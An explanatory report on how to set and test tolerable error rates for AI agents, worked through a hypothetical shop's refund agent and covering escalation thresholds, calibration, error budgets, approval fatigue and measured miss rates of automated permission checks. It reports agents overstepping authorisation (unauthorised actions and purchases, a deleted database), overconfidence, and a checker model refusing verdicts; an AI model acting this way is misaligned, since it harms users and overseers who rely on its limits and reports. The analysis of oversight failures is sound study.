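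For the batch, the tolerable rate is one error in 20,000 (0.005%). Checking 500 names properly would take longer than four minutes, but even a $100 review would raise the tolerable rate only to 0.25%. If the agent gets 3% of batches wrong, checking every batch would save the shop money as long as each check cost less than $1,200.

In the last column, the agent gets more freedom because a reviewer who misses half the errors prevents fewer losses. The agent itself is no safer. Reviewing all 1,000 payments would still cost $2,000 but would prevent only $1,200 of losses. The rule compares only two ways of using the agent. If both cost more than having staff handle the refunds, the shop shouldn't use the agent.

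Sometimes the reviewer takes over the job instead of approving or rejecting the agent's work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models this with a junior agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the junior should hand over if its chance of being right is lower than the senior's by more than the handover cost divided by L. Suppose the shop's staff get 99% of refunds right, a handover costs $2, and L is $80. The agent should then hand over only if it is less than 96.5% likely to be right. An agent with a 3% error rate is 97% likely to be right, so it would act alone, but it should hand over if the staff never made mistakes.

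The basic rule comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which worked out when a pattern recogniser, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should reject an input instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a choice between two classes. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs r, the machine should accept an answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − r. A $2 review costs 1/40 of an $80 loss, so r is 0.025, the 2.5% in the table, and the agent should pay without a review only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right. The shop doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above or below 97.5%.

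*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same threshold to language-model agents. It proves that any other threshold has a higher expected cost, provided the agent accurately estimates its chance of being right.

All of these versions treat actions separately, but a wrong action can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. Without it, the cheapest policy is to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. When errors spread through unreviewed actions, the best policy can be to review only some of them. In one of the paper's examples, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is 0.8 of the review cost.

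One customer's wrong payment rarely causes another's, so this correction matters little for the shop's payments. It matters more for record changes, because the agent reads those records again later. The tolerable rate for record changes should therefore be somewhat below C/(cL).

### Why an average error rate is not enough

The p in the rule is the probability that this particular action is wrong. Suppose again that the 3% average combines 900 routine payments, of which the agent gets 1% wrong, and 100 difficult ones, of which it gets 21% wrong. If the shop knows only the average, its best option is to review everything for $2,000 a day. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can review only the difficult payments for $200 and accept the nine errors among the routine ones, which cost $720. The total is then $920 a day.

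To do this, the shop needs calibrated estimates, so that actions rated 97% likely to be right are right 97% of the time. But calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system is perfectly calibrated if it gives its average success rate as its confidence in every case, even though those scores don't help identify which cases will fail. If the refund agent reported 97% confidence in every payment, staff couldn't use those scores to find the day's 30 errors.

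The estimates also have to separate right actions from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by comparing each successful task with each failed one and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. An agent that assigns its confidence at random scores 50%.

Agents tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents how likely they were to have succeeded at their tasks. In the worst case, an agent based on a Gemini model predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best-calibrated answers, but the agents were still overconfident.

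*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested. It suggests, as one explanation, that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen rather than criticise them. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking actions by likelihood of success, but not as probabilities.

The shop can use its own records to convert such a ranking into probabilities. It can group past payments by the agent's stated confidence and calculate what share of each group was wrong. If 4% of the payments the agent rated 99% certain were wrong, the shop should use 4% as the error probability for that group and review those payments, whatever confidence the agent reports.

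*Act or Escalate?* shows that expected cost rises with the size of any consistent bias in the estimates, because an overconfident agent lets mistakes through and an underconfident one asks for needless reviews. The bias may also differ between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could, for example, require higher stated confidence for damaged goods than for late deliveries if the agent is more overconfident about damaged goods.

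### Dividing an error budget

The act-or-review rule doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that got 2.4% of payments wrong would stay under the 2.5% threshold and still cost the shop $1,920 a day. To limit the total, the shop can use an error budget, an amount of failure or loss that it accepts over a period and divides among kinds of action.

The idea of an error budget comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that must answer 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter, which leaves an error budget of 0.001%. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers can release new features as long as some budget remains. If failures use it up, releases pause while engineers work on making the service more reliable. An independent monitoring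 system counts the failures, so developers and engineers can't argue about the result.

Google tries not to exceed its reliability targets by much, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. In one of its examples, a service that earns $1 million could raise its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement would bring in about $900, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

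Suppose the shop is willing to lose $500 a day to the agent's errors and divides the sum as follows.

| Kind of action | Daily budget | Loss per error | Errors allowed | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments | $400 | $80 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 record changes | $100 | $5 | 20 | 1% |

The shop puts the cost of a wrong record change at $5, up from the $2 assumed earlier, because some corrections require a call to the customer. It leaves look-ups out of the calculation because their errors cost only about $21 a day. At the present error rate of 3%, errors in payments and record changes together cost $2,700 a day, more than five times the budget.

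The shop could divide the same $500 differently, allowing fewer wrong payments and more wrong record changes. It makes sense to give more of the budget to the kind of action whose errors are most expensive to prevent.

The budget is stricter than the act-or-review rule. In the example with 100 difficult payments, the cheapest policy was to review only those, which left nine wrong payments a day. To get down to five, staff would also have to review 400 routine payments. Each review costs $2 and has a 1% chance of preventing an error, so the shop would spend $200 for every error prevented. That is reasonable only if a wrong payment costs the shop $200 or more, for example because some customers stop buying from it. If the shop would not spend that much, it should either raise the budget or find a cheaper way to prevent errors.

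Five errors a day is also an average. If errors are independent, an agent that gets exactly 0.5% of payments wrong will make more than five errors on about 38% of days, so the shop would get too many false alarms if it reacted to each one. Google usually sets its targets by the quarter and tracks them weekly or daily. Over 90 days, the shop's budget would be 450 wrong payments. The present agent, with 30 a day, would use that up in 15 days, and staff would then have to approve every payment for the rest of the quarter. This only works if somebody has the authority to take the agent off unsupervised payments when the budget runs out.

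A budget suits small, frequent losses, but a single wrong batch costs $40,000, more than the quarter's entire $36,000 budget for payments. Google also treats some equally frequent failures differently. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers can fix it while it runs, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut the service down during the repair.

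### Limits based on severity

Engineers who design systems that can kill people usually start from a fixed limit on how often a given kind of failure may happen. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, has four "safety integrity levels". The table gives the limits for each level from a draft of the standard (IEC, 1997); the current edition dates from 2010.

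| Level | Systems that act rarely: failures per time needed | Systems in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

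The levels apply to the safety system rather than to the equipment it protects. At the shop, the equivalent of the safety system is a check on the agent. The agent gets 3% of batches wrong and the tolerable rate is 0.005%, so a check would have to stop all but one in 600 wrong batches. A check that reliable would be in level 2. Since the shop runs one batch a month, a wrong batch would reach the check only about once every three years.

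The draft doesn't allow anyone to claim a failure rate below the lower end of level 4 for a single system. Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that figure is the lowest a designer may claim, and most of the band is above it. Two or more systems together can achieve a lower rate if they are sufficiently independent.

IEC also accepts that engineers can calculate failure rates only for hardware faults. For design mistakes, including software errors, they have to rely on careful methods and judgement. When an agent misreads a returns policy, no part has worn out, so the shop has to find the error rate by counting errors rather than calculate it from the reliability of components.

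Aviation has the best-known limits of this kind. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets an acceptable probability per flight hour for each level of severity. Failures that cause some discomfort may happen up to about once in 1,000 hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for failures that cause physical distress and possibly injuries, and about once in 10 million hours for those that seriously injure or kill a small number of people. For catastrophic failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours.

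The last figure comes from dividing an error budget. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours.

People sometimes apply the one-in-a-billion figure to AI without saying that it is a rate per hour. The refund agent takes about 417 actions an hour, so one failure in a billion hours would be one in more than 400 billion actions.

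Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is low, except in a few cases where the circumstances are extremely rare or the failure is physically implausible. The agency generally considers numerical analysis insufficient on its own because the inputs are uncertain. The shop could apply the same principle by ensuring that no single tool call can destroy the business. The PocketOS database would have failed this test, because an agent deleted it with one command.

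Unlike C/(cL), these limits don't depend on the cost of a review. They suit harms the shop is unwilling to put a price on, but setting them for minor harms can be expensive. The FAA has no probability requirement for failures that don't affect safety.

### Comparison with people

Another way to set a tolerance is to look at how often people get the same job wrong. If the shop's staff get 1% of payments wrong, an agent that gets 3% wrong would be worse than the staff, and one that gets 0.5% wrong would be better.

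Driverless cars provide some of the best data for such a comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

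The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. The cars had similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk ones, and Waymo raised them to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo points out that nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

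Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their good record against human drivers. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The same thing had happened in May, and cars had continued to enter construction zones after Waymo's corrections.

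The ban is consistent with the crash record because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how the cars handle freeway roadworks. Similarly, if the shop's agent handles ordinary refunds better than the staff do, that is no evidence of how it handles batches. The regulator also acted before anyone was hurt, presumably because a fault that returns after a fix could cause a serious crash next time.

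Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that a service has to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also warned that Waymo's software keeps changing, so crash figures from earlier miles may not describe the cars on the road today. Similarly, an AI agent's record may not describe its current performance once its supplier replaces the model.

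People seem to accept fewer mistakes from machines than from each other. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept in diagnosing osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The 44 people in the analysis included radiographers, secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. On average, they accepted 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

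The survey was an informal poll at a morning meeting, and everyone answered the question about people first. The group excluded one respondent who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would have narrowed the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Individual answers varied a lot, so the 6.8% is a poor guide to what any one person would accept.

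The 6.8% limit is also stricter than the error rates Lenskjold and colleagues cite for this diagnosis, which are 10% to 14% for people and 13% for the department's own AI. A department that insisted on 6.8% would have rejected a system about as accurate as the people it already relied on.

It is sensible to expect more of a machine, partly because many copies could fail together and partly because the department's AI couldn't learn from its errors, since regulators usually approve such systems in a fixed form. But a stricter limit does harm when it keeps a worse or slower process in place. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate system might be acceptable if it relieved a shortage of radiologists.

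### The argument against unsupervised irreversible actions

Some engineers hold that an agent should never take an irreversible action without approval, however accurate it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a decision rule under which an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the cost is above a spending limit, or the action is irreversible. An agent that was 99.9999% likely to be right would still have to ask before sending an email or making a purchase. Waghmare and Sufi, who class actions by severity, likewise recommend that agents never take the most severe class of action alone.

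Requiring approval for irreversible actions costs little when they are as rare as in Anthropic's sample, where they appeared to make up 0.8% of tool calls. The refund agent would need 1,000 approvals a day, because every ticket ends in a payment that is hard to recover. If the agent got only 0.5% of payments wrong, the approvals would cost $2,000 a day and prevent at most $400 in losses. The average loss alone therefore can't justify requiring approval however accurate the agent is.

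One possible support is that an irreversible loss could be unlimited, though most are limited, like an $80 payment that the shop never gets back. If the loss were infinite, no error rate above zero would be tolerable, because C/(cL) approaches zero as L grows. But this would rule out the action even with a reviewer, which isn't what the argument's supporters want. Unless the reviewer catches every error, some chance of the infinite loss remains, so the expected loss is still infinite.

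Very large losses are a better reason to require approval than infinite ones. Suppose the agent could wipe the order database and its backups, at a cost of $5 million. If a review costs $2, the tolerable error rate is $2 divided by $5 million, or one in 2.5 million. An agent might be that reliable, but the shop would have no practical way to confirm it, and it wouldn't survive the first such loss. The shop should at least require approval for this action, and preferably remove the agent's permission to take it.

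Irreversible actions can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. Dealing with the complaint costs the shop $20, but the customer suffers harm worth $2,000. The shop will tolerate an error rate of 10% if it counts only its own loss, but only about 0.1% if it also counts the customer's. This is a strong reason to include everyone's losses in L, although the tolerable rate is still above zero when they are included.

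Having an employee approve the agent's actions doesn't give the shop its customers' consent, because the employee will miss some errors and the customers haven't agreed to that risk either. If the shop has no right to expose customers to serious risks for its own profit without their consent, whatever the calculation shows, then it should ask them, for example by having them confirm an address before the agent sends anything to it.

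The case for always asking also assumes that waiting is harmless. Suppose the agent notices, ten minutes before the courier arrives, that somebody has probably used a stolen card to order the shop's last $600 phone. No staff member will see a request in time. Cancelling is irreversible, because another customer will buy the phone at once, and it costs the shop $50 in lost goodwill if the order was genuine. If the agent is 90% sure of the fraud, the expected cost is $540 for waiting and $5 for cancelling. It should therefore cancel, despite a 10% chance of being wrong. In general, if waiting for a review costs D on average, the tolerable rate rises from C/(cL) to (C + D)/(cL).

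People also take irreversible actions and make mistakes. The shop's employees send emails and make payments without a colleague approving each one. If no level of accuracy could justify acting alone, the employee who approves the agent's payments would need an approver too. So irreversibility can't be the whole reason for treating agents differently.

Better reasons for caution are that agents can do damage quickly, that copies of an agent share its errors, and that agents are overconfident. But these problems vary between agents, and the shop can measure them and reduce some, for instance with rate limits. They justify strict approval while an agent's error rate is unknown, and less approval as the evidence improves.

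Regulators already treat driverless cars this way. A car can't undo a turn into oncoming traffic, and nobody approves each turn in advance. Remote staff help when a car has a problem, as Sataua notes, but California still let Waymo's cars drive themselves on city streets after the freeway ban. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

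Under the same approach, the shop has a person approve every batch and every email containing customer data, because one error could do far more harm than a review costs. The agent can send $80 payments without approval once the shop has good evidence that the agent gets at most 0.5% of them wrong.

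## How approval steps and automated checks change the error rate

The shop's agent gets an assumed 3% of payments wrong, and the budget allows 0.5%. The shop can meet that limit without improving the agent if approval steps or automated checks stop five out of every six wrong payments before the money goes out.

### Misses, false alarms and the errors that remain

A check is a person or program that can stop an action before it takes effect. Its miss rate is the share of wrong actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. The residual rate is the failure rate left after the check:

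residual rate = original rate × miss rate

A reviewer who catches half of the errors has a miss rate of 50% and would cut the day's 30 wrong payments to 15. To cut the error rate from 3% to 0.5%, the shop needs a miss rate of no more than 0.5/3, or about 16.7%.

A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. A check that blocks every payment catches all the wrong ones but also stops all the good ones. A check that blocks a random 10% of payments misses 90% of the wrong ones and stops 10% of the good ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any random check, so a check is useful only if its rates add up to less than that.

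Even a low false alarm rate can cause a lot of work, because most payments are correct. With 970 correct payments a day, a 3% false alarm rate blocks about 29 of them, nearly as many as there are wrong payments to find.

### Approval fatigue

The simplest check is to ask a person for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

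A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The shop's staff would approve 97% of payments even if they reviewed every one and never made a mistake. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, and Anthropic takes the contrast with individual commands as a sign that many people approve those by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue. After enough requests, people stop reading them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

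Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and requests that didn't make a command's effect clear did in 31.

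Asking users for approval less often may not be enough to restore their attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules about what an agent could do. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision in advance, and the other 114 told the agent to ask. These participants saw fewer requests for overreaching actions than people using other designs, but they approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

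A clearer request may help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a review screen that spells out an action's consequences with a log containing the same evidence. People using the screen understood the actions better and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference. For the shop, this suggests writing the request as "pay $80 to a card that did not pay for this order" instead of showing the raw tool call.

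### An automated check in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode has another model approve actions instead of the user. Low-risk actions skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter gives only a yes or no answer, and if it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode brings the user back in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

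Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls made for its own employees, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

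The 17% is about nine missed actions, too few for a precise rate. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed may well be harder to recognise, which would make the true miss rate higher.

Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off approvals, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

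### People and the check on the same commands

By August 2026, Anthropic was ready to make auto mode the default for its individual and team plans, and it supported the decision with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

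The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's performance stayed the same. At four minutes per payment, a member of the shop's staff would reach the fiftieth payment in a little over three hours.

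If a review catches 13.6% of errors (c = 0.136), a $2 review of an $80 payment pays for itself only when more than 18% of payments are wrong.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by clicking "approve", so people protecting their own data might do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the check to catch than the overeager actions in the March test.

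Anthropic found a smaller difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences between users or their work.

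The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But by November, auto mode, which relies on the automated check, had become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### When two checks miss the same errors

When either of two checks can block a payment, their combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors that got past the first. If each check misses 20% of wrong payments, the combined rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, only if they fail independently. If both miss exactly the same payments, the second check catches no additional errors and the combined rate stays at 20%.

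In the August experiment, people and the program judged the same commands, so we can test whether their decisions were independent. Anthropic reports that the program blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped 6 that the program allowed. The number of commands that both stopped and the number that both allowed can be calculated from the totals.

| | People stopped it | People approved it |
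|---|---|---|
| Program blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Program allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If people and the program had failed independently, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands (86.4% × 11.0%). In fact, both missed 110, or 10.4%. People stopped 14.6% of the commands that the program blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where the shop would most need human review.

At these rates, the shop would have about 3.3 wrong payments a day with the program alone, and about 3.1 if staff also reviewed everything the program allows. The extra reviews would cost nearly $2,000 a day and prevent about $14 of losses.

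The second check also adds false alarms when either check can block a payment. Claude Code, by contrast, blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it. This reduces false alarms but increases misses, as the March figures show.

### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the same check and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They wrote 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests made the goal clear but did not always specify which items the agent was allowed to act on.

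Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and 115 of the unauthorised actions (81%) got past the check. The check blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

Some of the missed actions never reached the check, because Claude Code exempts certain kinds of change from it. Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the check, which missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones among them. If a share s of the wrong actions reaches a check and it catches a share c of those, its overall miss rate is 1 − sc. Here about 64% of the unauthorised actions reached the check and it caught about 30% of those, which gives the overall miss rate of 81%.

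The larger reason for the gap between 17% and 81% is the choice of actions tested. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real work, and someone had already thought each one looked wrong. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to find where the check fails. They say their result reflects "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction" of Anthropic's figure. Neither figure is the miss rate for coding in general, let alone for refunds.

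In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later showed that the checks' judgments depend heavily on what the user has spelled out. They gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three products. They then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and had the checks judge the recorded actions again.

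| Product | Misses, original request | False alarms, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 10% | 20% to 26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the two rates add up to 91%, 103% and 111%, so the checks did about as well as blocking at random. They had little chance of doing better because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

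The checks were also inconsistent. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions in the original runs. When Yang and colleagues sent it the same actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict whenever it was asked for a second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, which the miss rate alone would not show.

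Across ten model settings in a common test, stating the limits reduced the check's misses from 58% to 9%. Also giving the check the agent's tool results reduced misses to 2%, and adding current details such as each item's owner reduced them to 1%. Without stated limits, this extra information made no overall difference. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a shop's written policy may not be. Even so, a check on refunds should have the full refund rules and the order and delivery records, because the amount and the customer's name aren't enough to tell whether an $80 payment is allowed.

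### Agents that ask before they act

OpenAI trains its agents to ask the user for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases and emails. It measures confirmation recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asks.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 92% over 607 tasks for Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% overall and 100% for financial transactions for ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's abilities. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because of limitations in the test. The three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scored 98% to 100% on financial transactions and 93% or 94% on general confirmations.

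Asking for confirmation prevents an error only if the user notices it. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical prompts, it made 13 errors, of which 5 were irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. With a confirmation recall of 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to achieve that reduction. If they caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did, confirmations would prevent about an eighth of the errors. A proposed purchase is easier to judge than a line of code, so the actual reduction is probably between these two figures.

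An example of the remaining 8% soon followed. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...", and it bought the eggs without asking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the cost as $31.43. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was investigating why the agent occasionally failed to ask.

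High recall in one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, where OpenAI counted unintended outcomes instead of confirmations. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 98% on confirming financial transactions, had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0% without a written policy on when to ask and 7.4% with one. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. In this test, replacing the model reduced unauthorised transactions slightly more than giving the old model the policy. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict those in ordinary use.

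In the AuthorizationBench tests, Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of runs where it did not. The overall rate was 19.2%, so agents consulted the user in a little under a third of runs. Consulting the user may not have caused the lower rate, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep.

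The simulated user in these tests refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so approval fatigue can't have caused the 14.0%. In those runs, the agents must have asked about something else, asked too late or gone ahead anyway.

### The refund agent with a check

The table applies some of these miss rates to the shop's 30 wrong and 970 good payments a day. The rates are illustrative, since they all come from coding agents and nobody has measured them on refunds.

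| Source of the borrowed rates | Miss rate | Residual rate | Wrong payments a day | Good payments blocked a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 2.6% | 26 | Not measured |
| Claude Code's check, ambiguous requests | 81% | 2.4% | 24 | 192 |
| Claude Code's check, real overeager actions | 17% | 0.51% | 5.1 | 4 |
| Claude Code's check, limits stated | 8% | 0.24% | 2.4 | 19 |

With a miss rate of 17%, the shop slightly exceeds its 0.5% error budget, by about nine wrong payments a quarter. With reviewers who catch only 13.6% of errors, its error rate is about five times the budget. These results also depend on the agent's original error rate of 3%. If the agent actually gets 6% of payments wrong, every residual rate in the table doubles.

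The best setting for the shop may differ from the best one for programmers, who dislike interruptions. Suppose staff review every blocked payment, at $2 each, and always judge it correctly. With both stages of Claude Code's check, the shop would lose $408 a day to missed errors and spend $58 reviewing 29 payments, a total of $466. With the fast filter alone, it would lose $158 and spend $221 reviewing about 110 payments, a total of $379. About a quarter of those 110 payments would be wrong, compared with 3% of all payments, which might also give staff more reason to read each one.

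No miss rate in the table is low enough for the batch tool. With 3% of batches wrong, a 17% miss rate leaves about one bad batch in 200, while the tolerable rate is one in 20,000. Even with the program's 11% miss rate from the August experiment, the shop would need three checks that each miss errors independently of the others.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand suits the shop better than Anthropic's own experiment might suggest. The testers were clicking through dozens of requests, while the shop runs one batch a month and its reviewer can spend hours comparing the customer list with the orders. The shop should also keep the staged release, because it hasn't measured how often that reviewer misses errors either.

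## How much testing shows that an error rate is low enough

Before the shop lets its refund agent send $80 payments without approval, it needs evidence from its own tickets that at most 0.5% of those payments go wrong. The lower the acceptable error rate, the more payments it has to examine.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop examines n payments and finds no errors. If every payment had an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The shop can reject any value of p that would make a clean run very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The highest value it can't reject satisfies

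(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. The 3 applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula that also works for other levels, and at 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

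To show that its agent's error rate is below 0.5%, the shop needs 3/0.005 = 600 payments without an error, which the agent makes in about 14 hours. To show that fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong, it would need three million payments without an error, which would take more than eight years. Showing that the batch tool meets its tolerable rate of 0.005% would take 60,000 batches without an error. At one batch a month, that is 5,000 years, so the shop can't justify running batches unsupervised by counting how many had no errors.

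An agent that only just meets the limit, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by handling 600 payments without an error. Even an agent with a rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance. A shop that requires a perfect record will therefore reject many agents that are good enough. It can reject fewer of them by examining more payments and allowing some errors.

### When the test turns up an error

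An agent that makes one wrong payment may still be within the limit, but the shop has to examine more payments to show this, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

| Wrong payments found | Payments needed for a limit of 0.5% | Payments needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3 million |
| 1 | 950 | 4.7 million |
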